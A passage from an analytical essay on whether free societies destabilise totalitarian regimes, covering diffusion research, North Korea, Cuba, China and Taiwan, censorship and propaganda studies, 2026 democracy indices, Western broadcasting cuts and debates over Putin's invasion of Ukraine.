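The political scientist Henry Hale calls a series of linked revolts a regime change cascade. In *Regime Change Cascades* he concludes that cascades seldom produce democracy and that many supposed cascades were not cascades. In a later article, *How Should We Now Conceptualize Protest Diffusion and Regime Change*, he explains the timing of the 1989 and 2011 revolts chiefly by expectations about succession. When officials think an unpopular ruler will soon be gone, they start looking for the next patron, and protests become a weapon in their struggle.

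The rulers' ages fit this well. In 1989 Erich Honecker of East Germany was 77 and ill, and Zhivkov was 78. In early 2011 Mubarak was 82, and many Egyptian officers disliked the prospect of his son Gamal succeeding him. By contrast, Assad was only 45, and the Arab monarchies had settled rules of succession. Mubarak's age helps explain why the protests brought him down. But he had been old for some time, so it doesn't explain why they began eleven days after Ben Ali fled.

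Economic explanations also have trouble accounting for the timing. World food prices reached a record that winter, the Middle East depends more on imported food than any other region, and about a quarter of its young people in the labour force were unemployed. But food prices had also jumped in 2007–08, causing riots there without toppling a ruler, and youth unemployment had been high for years. Libya and Bahrain were oil producers that could afford to subsidize bread, yet their revolts began within four days of Mubarak's resignation. Hardship made people ready to protest, but the example of earlier revolts best explains when they did.

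Waves like these may be rare. In *Why Democracy Protests Do Not Diffuse*, Brancati and Lucardi (2019) found that between 1989 and 2011, countries were not generally more likely to have democracy protests after a neighbour had had one. Brancati's *Why Democracy Protests Are Not Common Today* (2017) attributes such protests to economic crises and close elections at home. In *Findings in Search of a Controversy and in Need of More Data*, Bunce and Wolchik (2019) replied that no serious scholar had ever claimed that protests commonly spread this way. That seems fair. An average over 23 years is compatible with two or three great waves in which imitation mattered a great deal, but it also means that a dictator can usually ignore a demonstration in a neighbouring country.

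### Tunisia's democracy and Syria's war

Tunisia became a free society for a time. It adopted a democratic constitution in January 2014 and held competitive elections that year and in 2019. For seven years, Algerians, Egyptians and Libyans could watch a free Arabic-speaking country, but none of their countries adopted its system. Tunisia's economy stagnated and unemployment stayed high, which made its example less appealing. On 25 July 2021 its elected president, Kais Saied, suspended parliament, and many Tunisians celebrated in the streets. He later dissolved parliament, introduced a constitution that gave the president more power, and won re-election in 2024 after the authorities had jailed or excluded most of his serious rivals.

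The revolts in Libya and Syria had meanwhile become warnings. The Syrian war killed around half a million people and drove about half the population from their homes. When Algerians began demonstrating against President Abdelaziz Bouteflika in February 2019 and handed roses to the police, the prime minister reminded parliament that Syria's uprising had also begun with roses. The crowds chanted back that Algeria was not Syria, and Bouteflika resigned in April. Fear of a Syrian war did not prevent these protests, though it may well have kept people at home in other countries and earlier years.

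Protesters also learned from Egypt's failure. In Sudan, where the army removed Omar al-Bashir in the same month, crowds camped outside military headquarters with the slogan "Victory or Egypt", meaning they would not let the army take over the revolution as Egypt's generals had. Sudan's generals attacked the camp in June and seized full power in a coup in 2021.

Rulers also learned from revolts abroad. Houle and colleagues note that governments in Libya and Syria used more repression after seeing what had happened in Tunisia and Egypt. A dictator can't learn a comparable lesson about how to survive from the example of a prosperous free country.

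### Do democratic neighbours bring autocracies down?

Political scientists have also used data on nearly every country to estimate how much neighbours matter. Most of them measured whether autocracies became democracies, which combines two events, the fall of the old regime and its replacement by a democracy rather than another autocracy.

Gleditsch and Ward found that since 1815 a country with mostly democratic neighbours has had about a 75 per cent chance of being a democracy, against 14 per cent for other countries. Neighbours often have similar levels of wealth, which might explain the pattern. Gleditsch and Ward therefore estimated each autocracy's chance of becoming a democracy in a given year from its neighbours within 500 kilometres, its own wealth, civil war and several other factors.

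A typical autocracy's chance of becoming a democracy in a given year was below 1.5 per cent when few of its neighbours were democratic, and above 10 per cent when more than three-quarters were. At 10 per cent a year, about 41 per cent of autocracies would become democracies within five years. The estimated coefficients imply that a transition in a neighbouring country raised the yearly chance further, from 1.5 per cent to a little under 3, or from 10 to about 15.

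Brinks and Coppedge (2006), in *Diffusion Is No Illusion*, measured smaller movements. They used Freedom House scores from 1972 to 1996, on a scale from 2 to 14, and calculated the average gap between each country and the countries on its borders:

gap = average of (neighbour's score − own score)

Countries tended to move towards their neighbours' average. In a model that compares each country only with itself at other times, a country's score moved by almost a quarter of a point in the following year for each point of difference. In a model that allows only for differences between regions, it moved by 0.065 points, less than a third as much. Both models cover only the years in which a country's score changed, about a quarter of the total, so the effect in an average year is smaller than these figures suggest.

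Brinks and Coppedge point out that a gap with the neighbours does not start a change unless something at home has first loosened the old regime. They also found that unrest in neighbouring countries made change slightly less likely the next year, perhaps because governments took it as a signal to clamp down.

*Diffusion or Confusion?* (Houle and colleagues, 2016) studied separately whether autocracies fell and what replaced them, using data on 125 autocracies from 1875 to 2004. In an average year 7.8 per cent of autocracies collapsed, and democracies replaced nearly a quarter of those. The proportion of democratic neighbours had no detectable effect on whether an autocracy collapsed, but it had a large effect on what followed. An autocracy that collapsed had about a 50 per cent chance of becoming a democracy if half of its neighbours had become democracies in the past year.

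Democratic neighbours can make new democracies more common without making dictatorships more likely to fall. On average, an autocracy has a 7.8 per cent chance of falling in a given year and, if it falls, a 25 per cent chance of becoming a democracy, so its yearly chance of becoming a democracy is about 2 per cent. If democratic neighbours raise the second chance to 50 per cent and leave the first unchanged, the yearly chance doubles to about 4 per cent. A researcher who recorded only new democracies would see twice as many in democratic regions and might wrongly conclude that free neighbours were bringing dictators down.

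In their data, economic trouble better explains collapse. Economic crises also cluster among neighbours, which can make revolutions look contagious. Only 8 per cent of autocracies were in a growth crisis when none of their neighbours was, compared with 68 per cent when all of them were. But even a severe contraction raised the yearly chance of collapse only to about 10 per cent, so most dictators survive both recessions and free neighbours.

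This result is hard to reconcile with Gleditsch and Ward's. If 7.8 per cent of autocracies collapse each year regardless of their neighbours, then at most 7.8 per cent can become democracies, but Gleditsch and Ward put that share above 10 per cent in the most democratic regions. The two teams define democracy and neighbours differently, which may explain the discrepancy. If it doesn't, being almost surrounded by democracies must help bring an autocracy down.

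Other autocracies may matter more to a regime's survival than free countries do. Goldring and Greitens (2020), in *Rethinking Democratic Diffusion*, argue that revolts spread mainly between regimes of the same type, because a tactic that works against one single-party state or military junta is likely to work against another. They analysed 199 autocracies from 1961 to 2010 and report in *The importance of regime similarity to explain democratic diffusion* (2019) that an autocracy was noticeably more likely to break down if similar regimes had done so in the previous year. Geography mattered little once they accounted for this. All the regimes that fell in the Arab Spring were republics, not monarchies.

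China's leaders also seem to have paid more attention to similar regimes than to nearby ones. Between 1986 and 1988, mass protests shook or brought down governments in the Philippines, South Korea, Taiwan and Burma, all much nearer to China than Europe is. But in February 1989, two months before the student protests began in Beijing, Premier Li Peng told President George H. W. Bush that China wanted to avoid Poland's labour problems. Similar regimes also tend to suffer the same shocks, as the communist states did when Soviet policy changed, so part of what Goldring and Greitens measured may not be imitation. In data on 250 autocracies from 1949 to 2008, Tansey, Koehler and Schmotz found that regimes with closer ties to other autocracies were less likely to break down.

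If similarity matters this much, a free society is a poor model for a revolt against totalitarian rule, because nobody there has recently had to overthrow a secret police. It is a much better model for what to build afterwards. Houle and colleagues' findings on autocracies in general suggest that freer neighbours have considerable influence on what replaces a fallen regime but little on whether it falls.

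That conclusion is less certain for totalitarian regimes. Few of the autocracies in these data were totalitarian, and many were military or personal dictatorships with no official ideology for a free neighbour to discredit. Houle and colleagues also count any irregular change of leader as a collapse, including when one general ousts another. They do not count a peaceful succession after which the new leader relaxes control, although that is how Caplan expects comparison with free societies to work. China went from Mao's rule to Deng's without becoming a democracy, so it appears in the data as an autocracy that survived.

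## Regimes that have lasted beside freer neighbours

South Korea has been richer than North Korea since the 1970s and has elected its presidents freely since 1987, yet North Korea is still a totalitarian state, now under the third generation of Kims. Cuba's Communist Party has ruled for more than six decades about 150 kilometres from Florida, and China's has stayed in power while Taiwan changed from a military dictatorship into a democracy. Anyone who claims that totalitarian rule can't be stable while a freer society exists for comparison has to explain why these regimes have lasted, especially North Korea's.

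### North Korea

The Bank of Korea, South Korea's central bank, put North Korean income per head in 2023 at around 1.6 million won, about a thirtieth of the South Korean figure. The estimate is rough, since North Korea publishes few economic statistics, but no plausible correction would close the gap. West Germans in 1989 were only two or three times as rich as East Germans. The two Koreas also share a language and were one country until 1945, which makes South Korea an especially informative comparison for North Koreans.

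North Korea's regime has survived two successions beside a democratic South Korea. Kim Il Sung died in 1994, just before a famine that killed at least several hundred thousand people, and his son Kim Jong Il died in 2011. Both times the heir kept the ideology, the single party and the prison camps.

Kim Jong Un, the present ruler, also fits poorly with Caplan's claim that exposure to free countries demoralizes future leaders. He went to school near Bern, Switzerland, in the late 1990s. OHCHR's *Situation of human rights in the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2025), a United Nations report based on interviews with 314 people who had left the country, records that North Koreans hoped for better when he took over. Purges began in mid-2013, and by the end of the 2010s the government controlled daily life more tightly than it had in decades.

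Other members of the elite do seem to lose faith abroad. Thae Yong-ho, the deputy ambassador in London, defected in 2016, and Ri Il Kyu, a diplomat in Havana, defected in 2023. But an official who has defected can't become a reforming general secretary, so defections probably protect the Kims from the people Caplan expects to undermine them.

It is harder to establish how much ordinary North Koreans know about the South. In December 2020 the government adopted a Law on Rejecting Reactionary Thought and Culture. According to Daily NK, a Seoul news site that obtained the text, watching South Korean films can bring up to 15 years of hard labour, and distributing them can bring life imprisonment or death. A 2023 law forbids South Korean ways of speaking. OHCHR notes that these and related laws apply the death penalty more broadly than the law on murder does. A task force called Group 109 searches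 homes, computers and televisions without warrants. Before the pandemic, people who were caught could often bribe their way out, but this has become harder.

The Transitional Justice Working Group, a civic group in Seoul, interviewed 880 defectors and documented 60 execution cases between 2020 and 2024, in which 148 people died. CP24's *North Korea sharply increased executions during pandemic lockdown, rights group says* (2026) reports that the largest share involved foreign culture or religion, whereas before the pandemic the most common reason had been murder. Some executions for cultural offences took place far from the Chinese border, which suggests that South Korean programmes had spread throughout the country. The group warned against treating its figures as definitive.

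Newer accounts support this. Civicus Monitor's *North Korea* (2026) relays reports that the authorities executed students for watching foreign videos. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Report Highlights North Korea's Deepening Repression* (2026), Elizabeth Salmón, the UN's special rapporteur on North Korea, addressed a General Assembly committee on 27 October 2026 after reports of more public executions.

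Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who escaped. Few have escaped since the law took effect, so evidence about the past six years depends on a small number of witnesses. South Korea received 223 defectors in 2025, compared with 1,275 in 2015. Amnesty International (2026) published accounts of public executions for watching or sharing South Korean programmes, but all 25 of its interviewees had left by 2020, so they were describing the years before the new law.

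Surveys of refugees have a further problem. South Korea's Ministry of Unification questioned 6,351 of them over a decade and reported in 2024 that about 83 per cent of those who had fled between 2016 and 2020 had watched foreign videos at home. It is tempting to read this as the share of all North Koreans who had done so. But most refugees came from provinces on the Chinese border, where smuggled films were easiest to get, and the films may have given some of them the idea of leaving. Suppose that only 30 per cent of the population had watched, and that viewers were ten times as likely as other people to escape. The share of viewers among the refugees would then be

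(0.3 × 10) / (0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1) = 81 per cent

A survey result above 80 per cent is therefore compatible with most people in the country never having seen a foreign film. The same bias affects opinions, because people who flee presumably dislike the regime more than those who stay. Yet in several years, more than half of the recently arrived refugees surveyed by Seoul National University thought that most North Koreans supported Kim Jong Un. They may have been right, or they may have heard only what frightened people say in public, as Kuran's theory would predict.

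Even if the true share of viewers was far below 83 per cent, smuggled films circulated for about two decades before 2020 without any known revolt. Police terror could explain that as well as loyalty could. But it is hard to argue that the regime survived only because nobody in North Korea knew how South Koreans lived.

The regime has since tried to make South Korea less relevant as well as less visible. In 2024 it gave up its decades-old goal of reunification and began treating the South as a separate, hostile country. Presenting South Koreans as foreigners may weaken the comparison even for people who keep watching the South. It is uncertain whether this was Kim's purpose, and he may have cared more about justifying nuclear weapons aimed at Seoul.

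### Cuba and the relief valve

Cuba's leaders have dealt with a freer neighbour partly by letting people move there. In 1980 Fidel Castro opened the port of Mariel, and about 125,000 Cubans sailed to Florida. In August 1994, after a riot on Havana's seafront, he ordered the coastguard to stop intercepting rafts, and some 35,000 people left within weeks. In July 2021 Cubans held the largest protests since the revolution, and the police arrested more than a thousand people. That November the friendly government of Nicaragua dropped its visa requirement for Cubans, which gave them a land route to the American border.

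Up to a quarter of Cuba's population has left since 2020, according to independent experts cited in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Inside Cuba's Mass Exodus*. East Germany built a wall to prevent smaller losses. The Cuban government could bear its losses more easily because emigrants send money home, and because many of the next protesters would probably have come from the young people who left. But the country now has fewer workers and an ageing population. The Cuban case fits Hirschman's original argument that exit weakens protest. He saw the reverse in East Germany in 1989, when exit strengthened protest, but nothing like that has happened in Cuba so far.

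Cuba is weaker evidence than North Korea against the claim that totalitarianism can't last beside a free society, because the Cuban regime has changed. After succeeding his brother, Raúl Castro legalized many small private businesses and, in 2013, abolished the exit permit. Since 2018 Cubans have been able to use the internet on their phones. The regime still punishes dissent, but it has largely given up trying to run everyone's life. Caplan's theory predicts this kind of mellowing, although the loss of Soviet subsidies in 1991 would have forced some of it anyway.

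Events since January 2026 won't settle the question either. The United States has imposed an oil blockade on Cuba and, since May, secondary sanctions, which penalize foreigners who deal with the country. Cuba's economy has shrunk by more than 15 per cent since 2020, according to Wiredesk's *Cuba's Díaz-Canel says dialogue with US is stalled, denies island near collapse* (2026). The government approved 176 economic reforms in June, and President Miguel Díaz-Canel insisted that they did not amount to restoring capitalism. Rojas (2026), in *Cuban Regime Bets on Outlasting Trump While Citizens Struggle to Survive*, recounts that Havana's strategy in October was to hold out until Washington lost interest. On 5 December Donald Trump predicted that Cuba would soon be free and said that Havana wanted a deal, according to Elia (2026), in *Trump*.

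If the Cuban government falls under a blockade, its fall will be evidence about the effects of blockades rather than the effects of the American example. The blockade may even have weakened that example by giving the government a new excuse for poverty.

### China and Taiwan

Taiwan ought to embarrass the Chinese Communist Party, whose officials often argue that Western democracy doesn't suit China. Most people in Taiwan are of Chinese descent and speak Mandarin. They lived under martial law until 1987 and first elected their president directly in 1996. Taiwan's income per head in 2024 was about two and a half times China's.

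In 1990, though, Taiwan's GDP per person was more than 20 times China's. A Chinese citizen born in 1970 has therefore seen Taiwan stay ahead while the gap shrank enormously, and has seen life at home improve faster than almost anyone else in history has. The comparison with the past favours the party, and for such a person it may well outweigh the comparison with Taiwan.

Millions of mainland Chinese have visited Taiwan, making more than four million trips in 2015 alone. Nothing suggests that they came home rebellious, but nobody ran a controlled study of them, and the tour groups probably included few poor villagers. In August 2019 Beijing stopped issuing permits for individual tourists, probably more to punish Taiwan's government, which it distrusted, than to shield its own citizens from Taiwan's influence. Chinese censors do treat Taiwanese elections as sensitive, and in January 2024 the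 social network Weibo blocked a hashtag about the presidential vote.

China after Deng is an imperfect test of the theory because it is closer to Caplan's ordinary authoritarian governments than to his totalitarian ones. But under Xi Jinping, who took over in 2012, the party has moved some way back towards totalitarian rule, with more ideology in schools and less tolerance of private associations. Taiwan was free and prosperous throughout, but its example didn't prevent the tightening and may have encouraged it. In 2013 the party circulated an internal directive, Document No. 9, that warned officials against constitutional democracy, universal values and the Western idea of journalism.

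### Long survival and permanence

Defenders of the argument can reply that a regime may last a long time and still be doomed. Communist rule in Russia lasted 74 years and looked secure for most of that time.

Simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose North Korea's regime has a 2 per cent chance of falling in any given year. Its chance of surviving the 39 years since South Korea became a democracy would be 0.98³⁹, or about 45 per cent, so its survival should not be surprising. Its chance of surviving for two centuries would be under 2 per cent. At the 7.8 per cent a year that Houle and colleagues found for autocracies in general, its chance of surviving those 39 years would have been only 4 per cent. North Korea therefore seems more stable than most dictatorships. But people discuss it because it survived, unlike the communist governments of East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, which also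 bordered free countries.

Whether this reply succeeds depends on what counts as stable. If only permanent rule counts, no regime could ever be a counterexample, and a totalitarian world state would probably fail the test too, for the domestic reasons Caplan gives. If surviving shocks and successions intact is enough, North Korea is a counterexample, unless its isolation is somehow a reason to exclude it.

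OHCHR describes North Korea in 2025 as more closed than at almost any other time in its history. The government has fortified the Chinese border and, during the pandemic, ordered guards there to shoot on sight. Almost nobody has access to the internet, and the government executes people who smuggle television dramas, presumably because it thinks the dramas are dangerous. It has also restricted private markets, on which many families depended for food, in a country where more than 40 per cent of people are undernourished.

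The Kims may be wrong about the danger, and they have other reasons for the controls. The border closure began as a quarantine, and state grain shops bring in revenue that used to go to private traders. Forbidden films circulated for two decades without a revolt, which suggests that the regime could tolerate more than it now allows. But it has never tried opening the border, and its caution may be part of why it has survived.

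The claim that totalitarian regimes need a world without free societies is too strong. A regime can survive if its people and most of its officials have little contact with free societies, and North Korea can limit that contact by closing its border, without conquering South Korea. The country has fallen very far behind, but it has nuclear weapons, trade with China and a mutual defence treaty with Russia, to which it has sent soldiers. The reckoning that Caplan predicted for hermit states may be a very long way off.

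### Keeping the comparison out

China blocks many foreign news sites and social networks, but people can get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), a program that routes traffic through another country. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested what happens when students no longer have to pay even the small cost of a VPN.

Researchers recruited about 1,800 students at two universities in Beijing and followed them for 18 months, starting in late 2015. They gave a random selection of the students a free tool for reaching the uncensored internet. Some of those students also got encouragement for the first few months, including quizzes with small cash prizes. The quiz answers could be found in politically sensitive articles on foreign news sites, chiefly the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*. A control group received no tool. Because the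 groups were assigned at random, later differences between them can be attributed to the tool or the encouragement.

Access alone had almost no effect. Nearly half of the students who received the tool never used it, and hardly any of the others spent time on foreign news, though it let them read about Tiananmen or the wealth of Politburo families.

Students who had also received encouragement began to read foreign news and kept reading it after the prizes stopped. They learned more about censored events, trusted the government less, became more pessimistic about economic growth and were more likely to say they planned to leave China. When the free access ran out, about 23 per cent of them paid to keep it. Their earlier indifference came from underestimating how much they would value something they had never had.

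Chen and Yang also tested whether the news spread. Having a roommate who had begun reading foreign news raised a student's chance of correctly answering a question about a censored event by roughly 13 percentage points. But when they put this effect into a simple model of the whole student population, informed students remained a minority. China's censorship could therefore survive even if a great many people were given free access.

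The paper's subtitle is a question about whether China is closer to *1984* or to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where nobody needs to ban books because nobody wants to read them. Huxley's novel described these students better, at least at first. This is a difficulty for Arendt's view that each leaked fact would endanger the regime, because a leaked fact has no effect unless people read it, and they need some reason to look for it.

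The results are more favourable to Caplan. Students at leading Beijing universities are the kind of people who become officials, and those who read foreign news did lose confidence in the system. But they risked nothing by saying so in a questionnaire, and those who intended to study abroad were planning to leave. The results don't show that these students would have behaved differently as party secretaries twenty years later.

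Demand for uncensored information can also change quickly. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts found that when Beijing blocked Instagram in September 2014, many users who had shown no interest in politics acquired VPNs to get back on it, and then joined Twitter and Facebook, which had been blocked for years. Use of such tools also jumped in early 2020, when people in Hubei province wanted to know about the new virus. Foreign news likewise mattered more to East Germans once the crisis of 1989 began. Censorship that works by making foreign news slightly inconvenient to get is probably weakest in a crisis, when the regime needs it most.

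### Turning the comparison round

A regime may not need to keep out foreign news if that news makes foreign countries look worse than people expect. The political scientist Haifeng Huang observed in *International Knowledge and Domestic Evaluations in a Changing Society* (2015) that many Chinese people overestimated how good life was in rich countries, partly because of social media stories in which foreign governments were always honest and foreign welfare was always generous.

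Huang ran two survey experiments in China. He asked people factual questions about social and economic conditions abroad, then gave the correct answers to a randomly chosen group before asking everyone for their opinion of China. Those who had overestimated foreign conditions tended to think worse of their own country. When Huang corrected them, their opinion of China and its government improved.

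In Huang's account, the effect of foreign news depends on the difference between what people learn and what they already believed. If someone thinks a foreign country scores 9 out of 10 and the truth is 7, accurate news will lower their opinion of it, even if their own country scores only 5. Someone who had believed the propaganda and guessed 3 would think better of the foreign country after hearing the same news. The same broadcast could therefore increase support for the government in Shanghai, where people have heard a great deal about the West, and reduce it in a North Korean village. Huang's account may also help explain why West German television made East German viewers slightly more loyal.

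In *Information from Abroad*, Huang and Yao-Yuan Yeh (2019) then let Chinese readers choose what to read. People who were critical of the government and fond of the West tended to pick articles that were positive about foreign countries. Reading these articles often improved their opinion of China, because reputable Western journalism, even when favourable, was more sober than the rumours. Both studies measured opinions immediately after a short text. A person who follows foreign news for years will also read about elections, court cases against ministers and other things that corrected economic statistics don't address.

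Governments can achieve more by choosing which news to report. China's State Council has published yearly reports on human rights in the United States since about 2000, with many accounts of shootings and police violence, and in December 2021 the foreign ministry added one on the state of American democracy. When a crowd stormed the Capitol in Washington on 6 January 2021, Chinese state media gleefully compared it with the protests in Hong Kong. They report fistfights in Taiwan's parliament with the same glee.

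*Framing and Agenda-setting in Russian News* (Anjalie Field and colleagues, 2018) presents evidence that such coverage is strategic. The study examined more than 100,000 articles published over 13 years in *Izvestia*, a Russian newspaper close to the government. *Izvestia* wrote more about the United States in the months after the Russian economy did badly, and the coverage tended to emphasise American troubles. An editor would do this to persuade readers that times are hard everywhere, and the earlier calculation with an invented neighbour suggests that it could work.

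Unlike ordinary censorship, this kind of propaganda encourages people to compare their country with others, and the government cannot easily stop them when the comparison becomes unfavourable. In 2020 and 2021 the Chinese government contrasted its few deaths from COVID-19 with the hundreds of thousands in the United States, and many Chinese people were understandably proud. In November 2022, with Chinese cities still under lockdown, viewers of the football World Cup in Qatar noticed crowds without masks, and state television began cutting away from the stands. Days later a fire in a locked-down district of Urumqi killed ten people, and protests followed in many cities. The government abandoned its lockdown policy within weeks. The fire mattered most, and Qatar is not a free society, but the crowds in the stadiums had made the government's justification for lockdowns harder to believe.

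When a regime reports a scandal in a free country, it also shows its people how that country deals with scandals. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law. Parliament overturned it within hours and later impeached him, and the constitutional court removed him the following April. North Korean state media reported the uproar about a week after it began, with pictures of the crowds, as proof that the South was in chaos. A thoughtful reader in Pyongyang might have noticed that the crowds could demand their president's removal without being shot.

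### How free societies look in 2026

Propagandists can currently point to a worldwide decline in democracy. In its yearly survey, *Democracy Report 2026*, the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025 (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026). People who live in autocracies make up 74 per cent of the world's population, up from 50 per cent in 2005. Those in liberal democracies, which combine fair elections with the rule of law and strong checks on the executive, make up 7 per cent, down from 17.

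Nord and colleagues no longer class the United States as a liberal democracy, for the first time in over 50 years. They put American democracy back at its 1965 level, mainly because the president has gathered power at the expense of Congress, though they find that elections have so far held up. Freedom House still rates the United States as free, but its score of 81 out of 100 is three points lower than a year earlier and the lowest since the scale began in 2002. Freedom House also found that global freedom fell in 2025 for the twentieth year in a row, with declines in 54 countries and improvements in 35. Only 21 per cent of people live in countries that it rates as free, according to eNCA's *US earns its lowest-ever score on freedom index*.

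Part of the drop in V-Dem's population figures comes from a few very large countries, such as India, which V-Dem now classes as an autocracy. The average country's score has fallen by only about 10 per cent since its peak in 2012. Weighted by the size of each country's economy, the average has fallen by more than 36 per cent since 2000. So most of the free societies of 2012 still exist, but they hold a smaller share of the world's wealth, and the richest of them is less free than it was.

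How much American decline helps a totalitarian ruler depends on which free society his people compare with their own. North Koreans compare their country with South Korea, and American gridlock doesn't change the South Korean kitchens they see in videos on smuggled memory sticks. The decline probably matters more to officials in countries like China, who used to regard the United States as the model to catch up with and can now more easily tell themselves that their own system is the serious one.

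World opinion has moved in the same direction. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that, across about two dozen countries, a median of 49 per cent of people viewed the United States favourably and 36 per cent viewed China favourably. In the high-income countries that Pew polls regularly, favourable views of the United States had fallen from 51 to 35 per cent in a year, while those of China had risen from 23 to 32 per cent. The Democracy Perception Index, a survey of about 100 countries, already had China ahead that spring. Positive views minus negative ones came to +14 for China and −5 for the United States, down from +22 the year before.

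People can dislike the American government without wanting to live under the Chinese one, and opinion of democracy itself has been steadier. In Pew's 2023 survey of 24 countries, a median of 77 per cent called representative democracy a good way to govern. Yet in 12 rich democracies in 2025, a median of 64 per cent were dissatisfied with how their own democracy was working. In effect, people in free countries supply complaints that state media elsewhere translate and print. None of these polls covers North Korea, and pollsters in China can't ask freely, so the polls measure the reputation of free societies mostly among people who don't live under totalitarian rule.

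### The broadcasters after the cuts

Free governments have also been doing less to make their example visible. According to Freedom House, quoted by Democracy Without Borders, the United States and European Union members have turned sharply away from foreign aid for political rights. In November 2026 the United States declined to support the yearly UN resolution on North Korean human rights for the first time in 21 years, objecting to its references to the International Criminal Court (Jooheon Kim, *US declines to support UN resolution on North Korean human rights*, 2026).

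The largest change is in broadcasting. On 14 March 2025 President Trump signed an order to shrink the agency that runs Voice of America (VOA) and funds Radio Free Asia and Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty. Before then, the agency's networks claimed a weekly audience of 427 million. The next day VOA put nearly all its staff on leave, and it later resumed in only a handful of its almost 50 languages. The journalists sued, and the dispute was still going in November 2026, when a federal appeals court ruled that Kari Lake, the official in charge of the cuts, had unlawfully tried to fire VOA's director (Katz, 2026, *Appeals Court Rules Kari Lake Illegally Fired Voice of America Director*).

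Radio Free Asia, which broadcast in Korean, Tibetan, Uyghur and other languages, laid off most of its staff and stopped producing news at the end of October 2025. It resumed some broadcasts to China early in 2026. Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, based in Prague, kept broadcasting with a smaller staff. Judges ordered the agency to release the broadcaster's money, and the European Union offered €5.5 million in emergency support.

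South Korea also cut its broadcasts to the North after Lee Jae-myung, who hoped to calm relations, became president in June 2025. The army switched off its loudspeakers at the border, and the intelligence service ended radio and television broadcasts that it had run for decades. According to the monitoring site 38 North, these cuts and the American ones together removed roughly four-fifths of the foreign radio hours aimed at North Korea.

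The German research gives some reason to doubt that these losses matter much, since neither RIAS in 1953 nor West German television in 1989 seems to have spread protest. The losses may also matter little in China, where most people weren't listening and those who want foreign news can find it elsewhere with a VPN. North Korea is the exception because its people have no internet, few visitors and a border they can barely cross. Foreign broadcasts, heard on illegal radios, are one of the few sources of outside information that can reach them without a smuggler. Since North Koreans still have so much to learn about free societies, hearing about them should weaken this regime if it weakens any.

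## How rulers have acted against freer examples

The rulers of North Korea and China mostly deal with freer societies by keeping their own people from learning about them. Other rulers have attacked a freer society or pressed it to keep quiet, and a few times several have done so together. It is often hard to establish whether they feared the example itself, because a freer neighbour may also have an army, foreign allies and a community of exiles.

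### Fear of contagion

The political scientist Mark Haas argued in 2005 that the further apart two leaders' ideologies are, the more likely they are to see each other as threats. Redd (2007), reviewing Haas's book *The Ideological Origins of Great Power Politics, 1789–1989*, summarizes these as threats to the leaders' power at home as well as to their security abroad.

John Owen, another political scientist, reached a similar conclusion in *The Clash of Ideas in World Politics* (2010). He found that states had used force more than 200 times since 1510 to change or preserve another country's political or religious institutions. According to *Review Essay on John M. Owen* (Haas 2012), rulers who face a state with a rival ideology fear that its existence will encourage people at home who share that ideology. If they convert the rival, they remove the encouragement and also gain a likely ally.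 Owen's total includes liberals, communists and Protestant princes imposing their own systems, so it shows that rulers care how other countries are governed, not that tyrants usually attack free ones.

Owen thinks rulers feel this fear only at certain times. His cases cluster in 1520–1650, 1770–1850 and the period since 1917, when elites disagreed about the best regime and their own regimes were vulnerable. Fear declines when a government becomes more legitimate or better at repression, or when the rival ideology loses its appeal.

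Haas objects that Owen sees too little ideology in the years between. He argues that when one system is clearly doing better, its supporters relax, but the rulers on the losing side become more anxious. The tsars put off an alliance with republican France for years, despite strong military reasons for it, because they feared its effect on Russian society. Russia eventually allied with France, though, and Haas admits that nobody has established how strong the military reasons must be to outweigh ideology. In *When Do Ideological Enemies Ally?* (2021), he argues that the answer depends partly on how vulnerable a regime is to change at home.

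Realist scholars object that rulers mostly fear their neighbours' armies and alliances, and that talk of ideology is mere rhetoric. The two explanations make different predictions about a neighbour that is free but militarily harmless. If rulers fear its example, they should act against it anyway. They should also be more willing than realists would expect to tolerate an unfree neighbour that defies them abroad.

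### Putin and Ukraine

*What Putin Fears Most* (Person and McFaul, 2022) argues that Vladimir Putin invaded Ukraine because its democracy threatened his own rule. The evidence is mainly about timing. Putin barely reacted in 2002 when NATO announced that it would admit the Baltic states, and in May of that year he said Ukraine's relations with NATO were a matter for Ukraine and NATO. He became much more hostile after popular revolts in Georgia in 2003 and Ukraine in 2004, and again after large protests in Moscow in December 2011. Before the 2022 invasion, Russian troops already occupied parts of Ukraine, which was enough to keep it out of NATO, so Person and McFaul conclude that Putin must have wanted something more.

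John Mearsheimer, the best-known realist critic of Western policy on Ukraine, disagrees. In an August 2024 essay, reprinted by Pearls and Irritations as *Who caused the Ukraine war?*, he says Russian leaders feared NATO, the European Union and a pro-Western revolution in Ukraine, but feared NATO most. NATO's role in Ukraine worried them even though Ukraine was not a member, because the alliance trained about 10,000 Ukrainian troops a year from 2014.

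Defense Priorities' *Assessing realist and liberal explanations for the Russo-Ukrainian war* (2023) adds that the only post-Soviet countries Russia has invaded are Georgia and Ukraine, the two that NATO promised in 2008 to admit. When Armenians drove out their ruler in 2018, Russia did not send troops, and it remained Armenia's ally. Few Russians seemed to want a democracy like Ukraine's. In a 2021 poll by the Levada Center, a Russian polling organization, 16 per cent preferred Western democracy and 49 per cent preferred the Soviet system.

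The timing that Person and McFaul rely on fits either explanation, because Ukraine's revolutions brought in governments that were both more democratic and more pro-Western. Armenia is a cleaner test because it became freer without changing sides, and it suggests that a democratic revolution alone does not provoke an invasion. But Armenia is small, and Russians are more likely to compare themselves with Ukrainians, since Putin says the two are one people. The Baltic states offer the opposite test. They joined NATO and Russia did not invade, though Mearsheimer can answer that Russia was then too weak to stop them.

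Putin may not have seen democracy and NATO expansion as separate dangers. Doris and Graham, in *What Putin Fights For*, argue that the Russian elite saw both as parts of one Western effort to contain Russia. *NATO Did Not Cause Putin's Imperial War* attributes the war mainly to Putin's belief that Ukraine belonged under Russian control and rejects fear of NATO as a major cause.

If Putin feared Ukraine's example, he more plausibly feared its example of revolt than its example of ordinary life. Ukraine in 2021 was corrupt and much poorer than Russia, so ordinary life there held little appeal for Russians. But Ukrainians had twice driven out a ruler or his chosen successor, and Putin believed the West had helped them. Defense Priorities thinks he fears this kind of Western-backed regime change. If so, much of his fear concerned subversion rather than the example of a free country.

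### Six cases

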